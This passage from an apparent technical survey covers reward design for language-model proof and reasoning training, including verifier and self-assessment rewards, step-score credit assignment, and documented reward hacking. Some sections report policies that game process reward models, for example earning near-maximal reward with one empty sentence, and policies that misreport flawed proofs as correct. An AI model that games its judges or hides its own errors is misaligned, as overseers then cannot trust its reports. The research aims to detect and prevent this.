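Rewarding only the verdict can also make training unstable. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProofVerifier* that a verifier guessing at random between "valid" and "invalid" is right half the time, so training can reinforce reports full of repeated phrases and loops. In the runs that collapsed, severe degradation often followed within five to ten updates of the first such reports. They added a second model that withholds the reward from malformed reports. It judges only fluency, so a well-written report of an imaginary flaw could still pass this check.

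### Rewarding the writer for admitting flaws

The policy that writes the proofs has its own problem. Shao and colleagues found that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward. The policy writes a proof Y and then a self-assessment Z, which lists flaws and gives a grade in the same format as the verifier's reports. The reward is

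R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_Y and s are both the verifier's grade for the proof, and s′ is the policy's own grade. R_meta measures whether the self-assessment is accurate and justifies its grade. The table shows the highest possible reward in each case, with R_format and R_meta set to 1.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Policy claims 0 | Policy claims 0.5 | Policy claims 1 |
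|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor flaws) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The policy always earns the most when its self-assessment matches the verifier's judgment. If its proof has a fatal flaw, it earns 0.24 for reporting the flaw and nothing for calling the proof correct. Deliberately writing a bad proof and reporting the flaw is a poor strategy, because even a proof with minor flaws and a worthless self-assessment earns 0.38.

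This term also matters on problems that the policy cannot solve, where an answer checker provides no training signal. Suppose all eight attempts have fatal flaws, and the policy's output acknowledges this in two of them but claims success in the other six. The GRPO formula gives the two an advantage of +1.73 and the six −0.58, which trains the policy to be truthful about failing.

A logic reward and an honesty reward therefore favor the same behavior here, but only to the extent that the verifier's grade is correct. If the policy detects a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, it receives a reward of up to 1.00 for hiding the flaw and 0.76 for reporting it.

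The reward also does not encourage the policy to express doubt in its grade. Suppose the policy assigns a 60% probability to a proof being correct and 40% to it being fatally flawed. With R_meta at 1, the self-assessment term averages 0.144 if the policy grades the proof 1, 0.12 if it grades it 0.5, and 0.096 if it grades it 0. A grade of 1 gives the highest average whenever the probability of correctness is above 50%.

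Like the reward, the policy's instructions discourage presenting a wrong solution as correct, which they describe as the worst possible response. Shao and colleagues do not report a comparison without the self-assessment term, so it is unclear how much of the policy's truthfulness comes from the reward.

The self-assessment term does not seem necessary for writing good proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely copied DeepSeek's reward but removed this term by setting the two weights to 1 and 0. Their system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models with separate verification, scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point above the gold-medal threshold.

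### The training cycle and its results

As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a verifier that caught 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Shao and colleagues therefore alternated between training the verifier and training the policy. The policy started from the verifier's weights, and its new proofs became harder training examples for the next verifier.

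To grade the new proofs, the team ran the verifier many times on each one and used repeated meta-verification to confirm or dismiss every reported flaw. A proof received the lowest grade given in any report if enough confirmed reports gave that grade. If no reported flaw was confirmed, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. However, if every check misses a flaw, the proof receives a 1, and training on that grade teaches the next verifier to accept the flaw.

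For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. The experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. It scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results reflect the extensive search as well as the training reward. DeepSeek reused the dataset and reward method in a variant of its next general model, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

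A simpler option is to give the judge a marking scheme for each problem. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write schemes that award up to seven points for intermediate results and list common errors. A 20-billion-parameter model graded proofs with these schemes, and the grades served as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy that had first learned to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. The policy scored 40% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs, and 57% when it could use up to two million tokens on each problem. Partial credit distinguishes between failed attempts, but writing the scheme requires knowing in advance what a good proof contains.

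### Requiring every check to agree

One check that finds a flaw is enough to reject a proof, but flaws can be easy to miss, so a majority vote may accept a proof even when one check has found its flaw. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that voting barely improved verification, whereas rejecting a proof if any check found a flaw worked better as they added checks. When they had GPT-5-mini check progressively smaller parts of each proof, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

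The verifier from Kong and colleagues accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. In theory, this is very powerful. If each check independently misses a flaw with probability 0.3, all eight miss it with probability

0.3⁸ ≈ 0.00007

or about once in 15,000 flawed proofs. Wrong rejections accumulate too. If each check independently rejects a correct proof with probability 0.05, at least one of the eight does so with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With a probability of 0.1 per check, the figure is 57%.

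However, repeated checks by the same model are not independent. Suppose the model never notices the flaw in 15% of flawed proofs, and each check misses the flaw in the others 17.6% of the time. A single check then misses 30% of flawed proofs. Eight checks miss 15%, and running eighty would not lower that rate.

Kong and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The middle column shows what eight independent checks would achieve, given the error rates of a single check.

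| | One check | Eight checks if independent | Eight checks as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 23.0% | 0.0008% | 15.0% |
| Correct proofs rejected | 18.6% | 80.7% | 20.6% |

Correlated errors removed about two-thirds of the theoretical gain, but they also kept the cost in rejected proofs small.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, their number of effective independent votes is

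k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of φ = 0.39 between their errors, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The items were not proofs, and the correct label for each was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

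Moshkov and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on 300 mostly difficult proofs. Two versions of their model each checked every proof eight times, and they used a panel of three models from other companies to determine which proofs were correct. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured error rates, assuming that 20% or 5% of the submitted proofs are correct.

| Checks that must accept | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are correct, if 20% of all proofs are | The same, if 5% are |
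|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 40% | 13% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 37% | 11% |
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 81% | 47% |

Requiring unanimous approval makes acceptance far more trustworthy, but it rejects four out of five correct proofs. Even then, about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong if correct ones were rare. The 1.1% false acceptance rate is uncertain because it rests on only two proofs. One had a minor formal defect. The other used an invalid symmetry argument to support a claim that has a counterexample, and it also passed eight further checks by a third version of the model.

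The team used this rule to decide when to stop searching for a proof. Wrongly rejecting a proof only delays the search, because the proof can still be revised, while wrongly accepting one ends the search. As a training reward, the same rule would treat most of these correct proofs as failures.

Some of the rejected proofs may be incorrect even though human annotators accepted them. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but annotators had accepted. Nine contained a critical error that the annotators had missed, nine had minor errors, and only two of the objections were baseless. For a small Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Kong and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.5 had been too strict on 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected, often treating conventional omissions or notation as serious errors.

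How much a proof may leave out is partly a matter of convention, so a reward for proofs enforces some standard of completeness as well as validity. Experts differ on that standard. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 olympiad solutions, most with planted errors, on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

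### Rewriting a proof before checking it

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes proofs easier to check by having a language model rewrite them as a series of modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, along with any earlier results it uses. No module may depend on itself, even indirectly, which rules out circular arguments. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. A final step weighs the reported errors, because some may be typos or harmless ambiguities. The proof passes only if several runs all accept it.

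In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. This gap is easy to miss in a long proof, but it was clear once the premise and conclusion were side by side.

The team tested the method on 16 attempts at research-level problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single run of the module checks found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the whole proof directly. With either method, about three-quarters of the reported errors were real. Repeating the module checks raised the share of errors found to 71%, while repeating the direct reading found almost nothing more. On a larger set of 100 research papers with known errors, both methods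 missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took step labels from Lean, but this method relies on a language model for every judgment and can't guarantee that the judgments are correct. Rewriting a proof can also hide a flaw by fixing it, or introduce a new one, so the model compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects any differences it finds. Barkallah and colleagues have not yet used the verdicts to train a policy. They suggest training models to write proofs in this format from the start, which would make the rewriting unnecessary.

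## Turning step scores into training updates

A PRM, a solver or a proof judge produces scores, but a training update needs an advantage for every token the policy wrote. *Credit assignment* means using the step scores and the final result to determine which of those tokens should become more likely. The credit assignment rule can matter as much as the scores. In one experiment described below, the same PRM improved a policy under one rule and ruined it within 25 updates under another. Almost all the evidence concerns mathematics, and most comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

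### Sums, products and minimums

Suppose a policy writes two solutions to the same problem. One has five steps, which a PRM scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The other has two steps, both scored 0.9. The third step of the long solution is probably wrong, and the short solution is probably sound.

| Rule for combining scores | Five-step solution | Two-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.85 | 1.80 |
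| Average | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If these two solutions form the whole group and each receives a single reward, GRPO gives +1 to the higher scorer and −1 to the lower. Summing the step scores therefore trains the policy towards the flawed solution, while the other three rules train it towards the sound one.

When every score is positive, any extra step raises the sum, even a wrong one. Averaging removes this incentive to add steps but lets padding hide an error. Ten more steps scored at 0.9 would raise the long solution's average to 0.86, while its minimum would stay at 0.2. The product penalises long solutions, as explained in the section on PRMs. The minimum does not depend on length, but it cannot distinguish one bad step from four, and a single unfairly low score gives a sound solution a low result.

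Reinforcement learning normally values an action by adding up the rewards that follow it. This suits games in which points accumulate, but not proofs, because good steps do not make up for a bad one.

### PURE: credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed a mismatch in how researchers used PRMs. To choose among finished solutions, they typically took the minimum step score, but to train a policy, they added the scores up. The team's method, PURE, brings the minimum into training. It defines the *return* of a step, which is its credit before any baseline is subtracted, as

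- the lowest score from that step onwards, for steps up to and including the worst one
- zero, for steps after the worst one

Steps before the worst one led up to it, whereas later steps have no effect on the minimum.

The team's PRM can give wrong steps negative scores, so a return of zero is neutral. Doubling each score and subtracting 1 imitates this in the example. The table compares the two kinds of return for the five-step solution.

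| Step | Rescaled score | Return from summing | Return in PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the wrong step a positive return because two good steps follow it. PURE gives the wrong step a negative return, but it also gives negative returns to the two valid steps before it. This error shrinks over many rollouts because good opening steps also appear in solutions that go well, where they get positive returns.

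PURE implements the rule by reweighting the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone. Each score rᵢ becomes

rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

and the code then sums as usual. When the constant T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. With T at 0.1, the best of three values tried, the original scores in the example give totals of 0.20 and 0.90, which match the minimums.

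Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from training. The first three steps planned the work, and the other six carried it out with mistakes. Summing the step scores gave the first step a return of +2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07, which teaches the policy to plan but not to solve the problem. PURE gave every step a negative return, with the lowest, −0.32, at the first wrong step.

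For the main experiments, the team trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows results from training with PRM scores on every problem and answer checks on a tenth of them.

| Model | Untrained | Answer checks only | PRM scores only | PRM scores and some answer checks |
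|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25 when it used summed scores from the same PRM. By step 80, the model's average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, well below its level before training. With PURE, training on PRM scores alone worked about as well as training on answer checks and reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the steps.

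That success lasted until step 270, when the share of right answers fell sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising, because the policy had learned to get high scores without solving problems. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed this way. The table does not show the decline because it lists only each run's best checkpoint. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

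The gain from combining the two signals is less certain than it appears in the table. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, 4.5 of the 5.0 points gained over answer checks alone come from a single benchmark of 40 problems. The other two models gained less, but their gains are spread more evenly across benchmarks.

The baseline also affects credit. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting an average reward for every step. With a baseline of 0.1 per step, a five-step solution loses 0.5 and a two-step solution loses 0.2, even if their worst steps are equally good. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps, so its whole solution counted as one step. They avoided this by computing the baseline over tokens.

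### PRIME: token rewards from final answers

PURE needs a PRM trained on step labels, and that PRM stays fixed while the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, which avoids both limitations. PRIME builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that an outcome reward model of a particular form provides token-level rewards without further training.

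The method uses two copies of the policy's starting model. One stays frozen as the reference, and the other becomes the reward model. The reward for token t is

rₜ = β × log(π_reward(t) / π_ref(t))

where each π is the probability that a model gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05. A token that the reward model considers twice as likely as the reference does earns +0.035, and one that it considers half as likely earns −0.035.

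A response's score is the sum of these token rewards. Training raises the score of responses with correct answers and lowers the score of the rest, using the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary ORM and no step labels. Because the score has to predict whether the answer is correct, tokens more typical of successful responses than of failed ones tend to receive positive rewards.

In each round, the policy writes four responses per prompt and a program checks the final answers or runs code against tests. These results update the reward model and also enter the advantage directly:

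advantage of token t = Σ (rₛ − b), over all tokens s from t onwards, + (o − ō)

Here b is the average token reward in the other responses, o is the result of the check, and ō is the average result for the other responses.

PRIME therefore sums its rewards, yet training did not collapse, probably because its reward model learns token rewards whose sum predicts success and keeps learning as the policy changes. The direct answer reward on every problem probably helps too. The scores in the five-step example are separate judgments, so their sum of 3.85 does not predict success. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that summing also accumulates a PRM's errors, so the policy can exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

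Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first learned from worked solutions. The model initially averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. After 240 training steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with answer rewards alone. After 592 steps with PRIME, it averaged 43.9%. The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points is the difference between this last score and the initial one, so it includes improvement that answer rewards alone would have produced.

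Each PRIME step took 28% longer by the team's own timings, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time overall.

The reward model had to be updated during training. The team tried one that was trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then frozen. At first it was good at telling right responses from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell as the policy's writing drifted away from those examples. Reward models that were updated throughout training became more accurate, and the best results came from one that started as a plain copy of the policy.

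However, PRIME can reward a fallacy that reliably leads to right answers, just as an answer checker can. It spreads the information from an answer check over the tokens of a response, but adds no information about whether the steps are logically valid. The benchmarks count right answers and passed tests, so they would not reveal an increase in correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

### Conditional reward modelling: scores that multiply to a probability

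Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, give each step score a precise meaning in terms of the final result. Their *conditional reward model* estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that a solution of T steps succeeds is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)).

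The logarithm comes from *potential-based reward shaping*, an established technique for adding intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The reward for each step is the change it makes in a measure of progress, here the logarithm of the chance of success. These rewards add up to the total change in that measure, so a policy can't collect extra reward by adding unnecessary steps.

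Taking the scores in the running example as values of 1 − h(t) gives these rewards:

| | Step rewards | Sum | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step solution | −0.05, −0.11, −1.61, −0.11, −0.11 | −1.98 | 14% |
| Two-step solution | −0.11, −0.11 | −0.21 | 81% |

The sum is now higher for the sound solution, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The returns for the five-step solution are −1.98, −1.93, −1.82, −0.21 and −0.11, so the two steps after the mistake get almost none of the blame, much as in PURE. Padding no longer raises the sum either, because an extra step lowers it unless the step is certainly safe, in which case the sum stays the same.

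The paper defines a "wrong state" by the final answer, not by logical validity. The model trains on the Math-Shepherd data. If a solution has the right answer, the loss pushes h(t) down at every step, including any invalid ones. The false line "7 × 8 = 54" from the section on PRMs would therefore count as safe whenever a later line corrected it without comment. If the answer is wrong, the loss lowers the overall chance of success and raises h(t) at the step labelled as the first error.

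Those step labels greatly improve the reward model's choices. When it chose the best of 128 solutions to competition problems, it picked a right answer 38.2% of the time if trained without any error locations, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. Trained on labelled solutions from other subjects, it also beat an ordinary PRM by 2 to 6 points in biology, business, health, history and physics when choosing among 64 solutions.

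The team then used several rewards to train the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The averages below cover six benchmarks, with one attempt per problem.

| Reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks alone | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |

The policy began producing long, repetitive responses that scored well when trained with the ordinary PRM, but it remained stable with the conditional reward model, even without answer checks. The conditional model's lead over answer checks alone is 4.9 points, but it falls to 2.3 when two benchmarks with only 30 problems each are excluded. On one of those two, adding answer checks to the conditional model reduced accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

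### Joining step scores to answer checks

PURE and PRIME add the process signal to the outcome signal. High step scores can then partly offset a wrong answer, so a policy still gains some reward from steps that the PRM scores highly.

A *gate* prevents this by counting step scores only when the answer is right. One simple version multiplies the answer reward by the minimum step score. In the running example, the two solutions receive 0.2 and 0.9 if both reach the right answer, and zero if both are wrong, whatever their step scores. The policy therefore learns nothing from problems it always gets wrong, although step scores could be especially useful there. Of the solver-based methods described earlier, SPRING uses a softer gate of this kind, while PROOF-R1 limits answer credit to the steps that the answer depends on.

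A trainer could also discard every rollout on which the PRM and the answer check disagree. This removes flawed positives, along with wrong answers whose mistakes the PRM missed. On the remaining rollouts, the answer check alone would have updated the policy in the same direction, so the PRM only filters the data. The policy never learns that reaching a right answer through invalid reasoning is worse than reaching it through valid reasoning.

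*FAPO* keeps flawed positives but reduces their reward, based on the finding that they help early in training and hurt later. A right answer with no detected flaw earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a flawed positive earns 1 − λ, which is 0 at the default λ = 1. In three open models, flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of right-answer rollouts before this training began. When one of these models trained on answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but flawed positives stayed near 30% of its right answers. Penalizing flawed positives as severely as wrong answers slowed early progress but improved the final results.

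Giving flawed positives a reward of zero works in both phases without a schedule, because a rollout's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group. The table shows the advantage of each flawed positive under different rules for two groups of eight rollouts. The early group has two sound solutions, two flawed positives and four wrong answers, and the later group has five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong answer.

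| Treatment of flawed positives | Early group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward (1) | +1.00 | +0.38 |
| Same as a wrong answer (−1) | −0.58 | −1.29 |
| Discarded | No update | No update |
| FAPO's default (0) | +0.30 | −0.71 |

With FAPO's default λ, training encourages flawed positives while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and discourages them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. For other values of λ, the switch happens when the ratio of sound solutions to wrong answers passes 2/λ − 1.

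The method needs a detector fast enough to use during training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first error in a solution, penalizing it more the further its prediction was from the labelled step. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the researchers kept only those on which three separate runs agreed. On a test of flawed positives drawn from ProcessBench, the detector reached an F1 score of 89.4, compared with 87.8 for the Qwen model. The detector added less than 20% to the training time.

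FAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and science from 51.0% to 54.8%. It also reduced the share of flawed positives among right answers from 15.5% to 7.1% on one set of competition problems and from 10.9% to 1.7% on another. On multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier, the share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. The Qwen model used to identify these flawed positives had also labelled the detector's training data, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid the flaws that model detects. People who checked 20 responses from each set also found fewer flawed positives, with counts falling from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0, and from 10 to 7.

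A harsher penalty worked even better. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 when flawed positives earned the full reward, 34.6 when they earned 1/3, 36.8 at 0 and 39.6 at −1/3. At −1/3, the switch comes once there is one sound solution for every two wrong answers, so the early benefit of flawed positives may be briefer than the default setting implies.

Although the detector locates the first error, FAPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so valid steps are penalized too. The researchers also tried a reward based on the share of steps before the first error. It helped at first, but then the policy began to omit steps in which it had low confidence.

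### Are step rewards necessary?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from results inherently takes much more data than learning from step scores. They assume that each step has a true reward and that the learner sees only the total for a complete sequence of steps. The learner can then look for step rewards whose totals best fit the observed ones. The team proved that, with high probability, the error in the estimated value of any new policy is at most a constant times

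H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of observed sequences, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, δ the allowed probability of failure, and C a measure of *coverage*. The amount of data needed can grow with the cube of the number of steps, but not exponentially.

Coverage compares the new policy with the one that produced the data. C is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation to how often the old one does. Suppose each step offers two options, the data contain both equally often, and the new policy always takes the first. If the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices, C is 2. Whole sequences are much harder to cover because their ratio doubles with each step, reaching 32 after five steps and about a million after twenty. The proof shows that coverage of single steps is enough for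 learning from totals. Earlier analyses suggested that it required coverage of whole sequences, which would make it infeasible for long tasks.

This helps only if different routes lead to the same situation, as they do in chess. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, so two different derivations never reach the same one. Covering the last step then means covering the entire sequence, and C rises from 2 back to a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this in their analysis of a related training method. For ordinary token-by-token training, the theorem therefore gives little reason to think that answer rewards are as efficient as step rewards.

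The theorem also assumes that the observed total equals the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards are meant to represent validity, a flawed positive violates this assumption because it earns the full reward despite an invalid step. More data would not correct this. The theorem describes how efficiently a policy can learn to maximise a given total, but does not show that rewarding right answers produces valid reasoning.

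Many PRMs estimate the chance of success after a step, as Math-Shepherd's soft labels do. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that rewarding each step with this chance can lead to a worse policy, whereas rewarding the *change* in the chance leads to the best one. If the chance is 0.9 both before and after a step, the step earns 0.9 under the first reward and nothing under the second. Conditional reward modelling follows a similar principle but measures the change on a logarithmic scale.

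The evidence that step rewards improve training is mixed. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that PRMs often beat ORMs at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better. The experiments with PURE, PRIME and conditional reward modelling found gains of about 1 to 6 points from adding step rewards to answer checks. They measured these gains by final answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the reasoning improved.

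*Reward Granularity in RLVR* studied both process and outcome rewards, using grade-school problems and a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. Its process reward is the share of steps whose calculations match those in a reference solution, minus a penalty for excessive length. The paper measured accuracy on 1,319 test questions, but measured valid solutions and extra steps on a sample of 45.

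| Reward | Right answers | Valid solutions | Difference in length from the reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% answers | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.3% | – | – |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. The paper also labels its accuracy figures CoT-Pass@1, a measure that Wen and colleagues designed to require both sound reasoning and a correct answer. The paper's version checks only the answer, so the higher score for step rewards isn't evidence of better reasoning. The abstract's claim that step-only training gave higher step validity conflicts with the table.

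Step-only and answer-only training differed in validity by about eight solutions out of 45, which could be chance. If the difference is real, a plausible explanation is that the step reward checks each calculation against a list of expected numbers but doesn't check whether one line follows from another. The step-only model often repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation, and a GPT-4o judge frequently found contradictions in its solutions.

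## How models exploit validity rewards, and the defences

The half-billion-parameter model that repeated steps while matching a list of expected numbers was probably a mild case of reward hacking. In the worst documented cases, the reward reaches its maximum while the policy solves no problems. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and small models, although one case involves a prover with 560 billion parameters.

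### How training magnifies a judge's mistakes

A judge's error rate is measured on a test set, but training changes the text that the judge scores. The policy writes many responses, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any kind of text that the judge overrates therefore becomes more common, even if it was too rare to appear in the test set.

The exact solution of the penalised objective, given in the first section, shows how large this effect can be. It multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. Suppose a judge gives 0.90 to sound solutions, 0.30 to ordinary flawed ones and 0.95 to one rare kind of flawed solution. The policy initially produces the rare kind once in 10,000 responses, and β is 0.05.

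| Kind of response | Easy problem, before | Easy problem, after | Hard problem, before | Hard problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 99.9% | 0.001% | 3.5% |
| Flawed, scored correctly | 49.99% | 0.0006% | 99.989% | 2.1% |
| Flawed, overrated | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 94.4% |

The judge makes the same mistake on both problems, but the policy already writes many sound solutions to the easy one, and training mostly reinforces those. On the hard problem, the overrated text is ten times as common as sound work and comes to dominate the responses. Stronger optimisation makes overrated text dominate on easy problems too. With β at 0.005, such text would make up about four-fifths of the responses to the easy problem.

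*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same process in general terms. Strong optimisation moves a policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, and the judge scores such text mostly on superficial signs of quality. This text is also often easier to produce than a real solution.

Searching for high scores can have this effect without any training. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a PRM that gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The search kept that solution and returned a wrong answer. They trace such errors to wording that often accompanies highly rated steps in the training data. Their correction finds the features inside the PRM that match this wording and averages the score over each feature being present and absent.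 They tested it for choosing among solutions, so its effect when training a policy is unknown.

### Policies trained only on PRM scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined open PRMs from Skywork and Alibaba's Qwen team. They first altered solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways and measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four changes in the table preserve the meaning.

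| Change | Qwen PRM, 7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

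Changes in style barely affected either PRM's scores, but both PRMs detected corrupted logic unevenly. Skywork's PRM barely lowered its scores for false assumptions. The Qwen PRM lowered its scores by a full point for many solutions with a false assumption and by almost nothing for many others. The results for mismatched questions are unclear. According to the paper's text, Skywork's PRM reliably detected them and the Qwen PRM mostly missed them, but the averages point slightly the other way. A small change in score for a missing question is less worrying, since the steps may still follow from one another.

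Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, using PRM scores as the only reward. In the abstract, they summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

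The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate mathematics that was wrong. To find out how much of its reward came from style, the team reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The other 57% can hardly reflect better reasoning, because accuracy stayed near zero.

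Rewording ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average, while rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered them eight times as much. The two measurements used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a larger drop would be expected if training had led the policy to write the unusual kind of text whose scores depend on style.

The policy trained on the Qwen PRM's scores ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a PRM that detects the first wrong step has no error to penalise. This happened even though the reward was the score of the worst step, a rule that the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits with preventing policies from writing "thinking" steps without solving the problem. The rule stops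 good steps from making up for a bad one, but it does not require any good steps.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that raises the score of flawed solutions and found that PRMs differ greatly in how well they resist it.

The training runs used a weak policy on very hard problems without checking answers, conditions similar to those of the hard problem in the first table. Larger policies trained on easier problems have done better, at least for a while, as Cheng and colleagues found with PURE.

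### Exploits by type of reward

| Reward | What it checks | Ways to satisfy it without valid reasoning |
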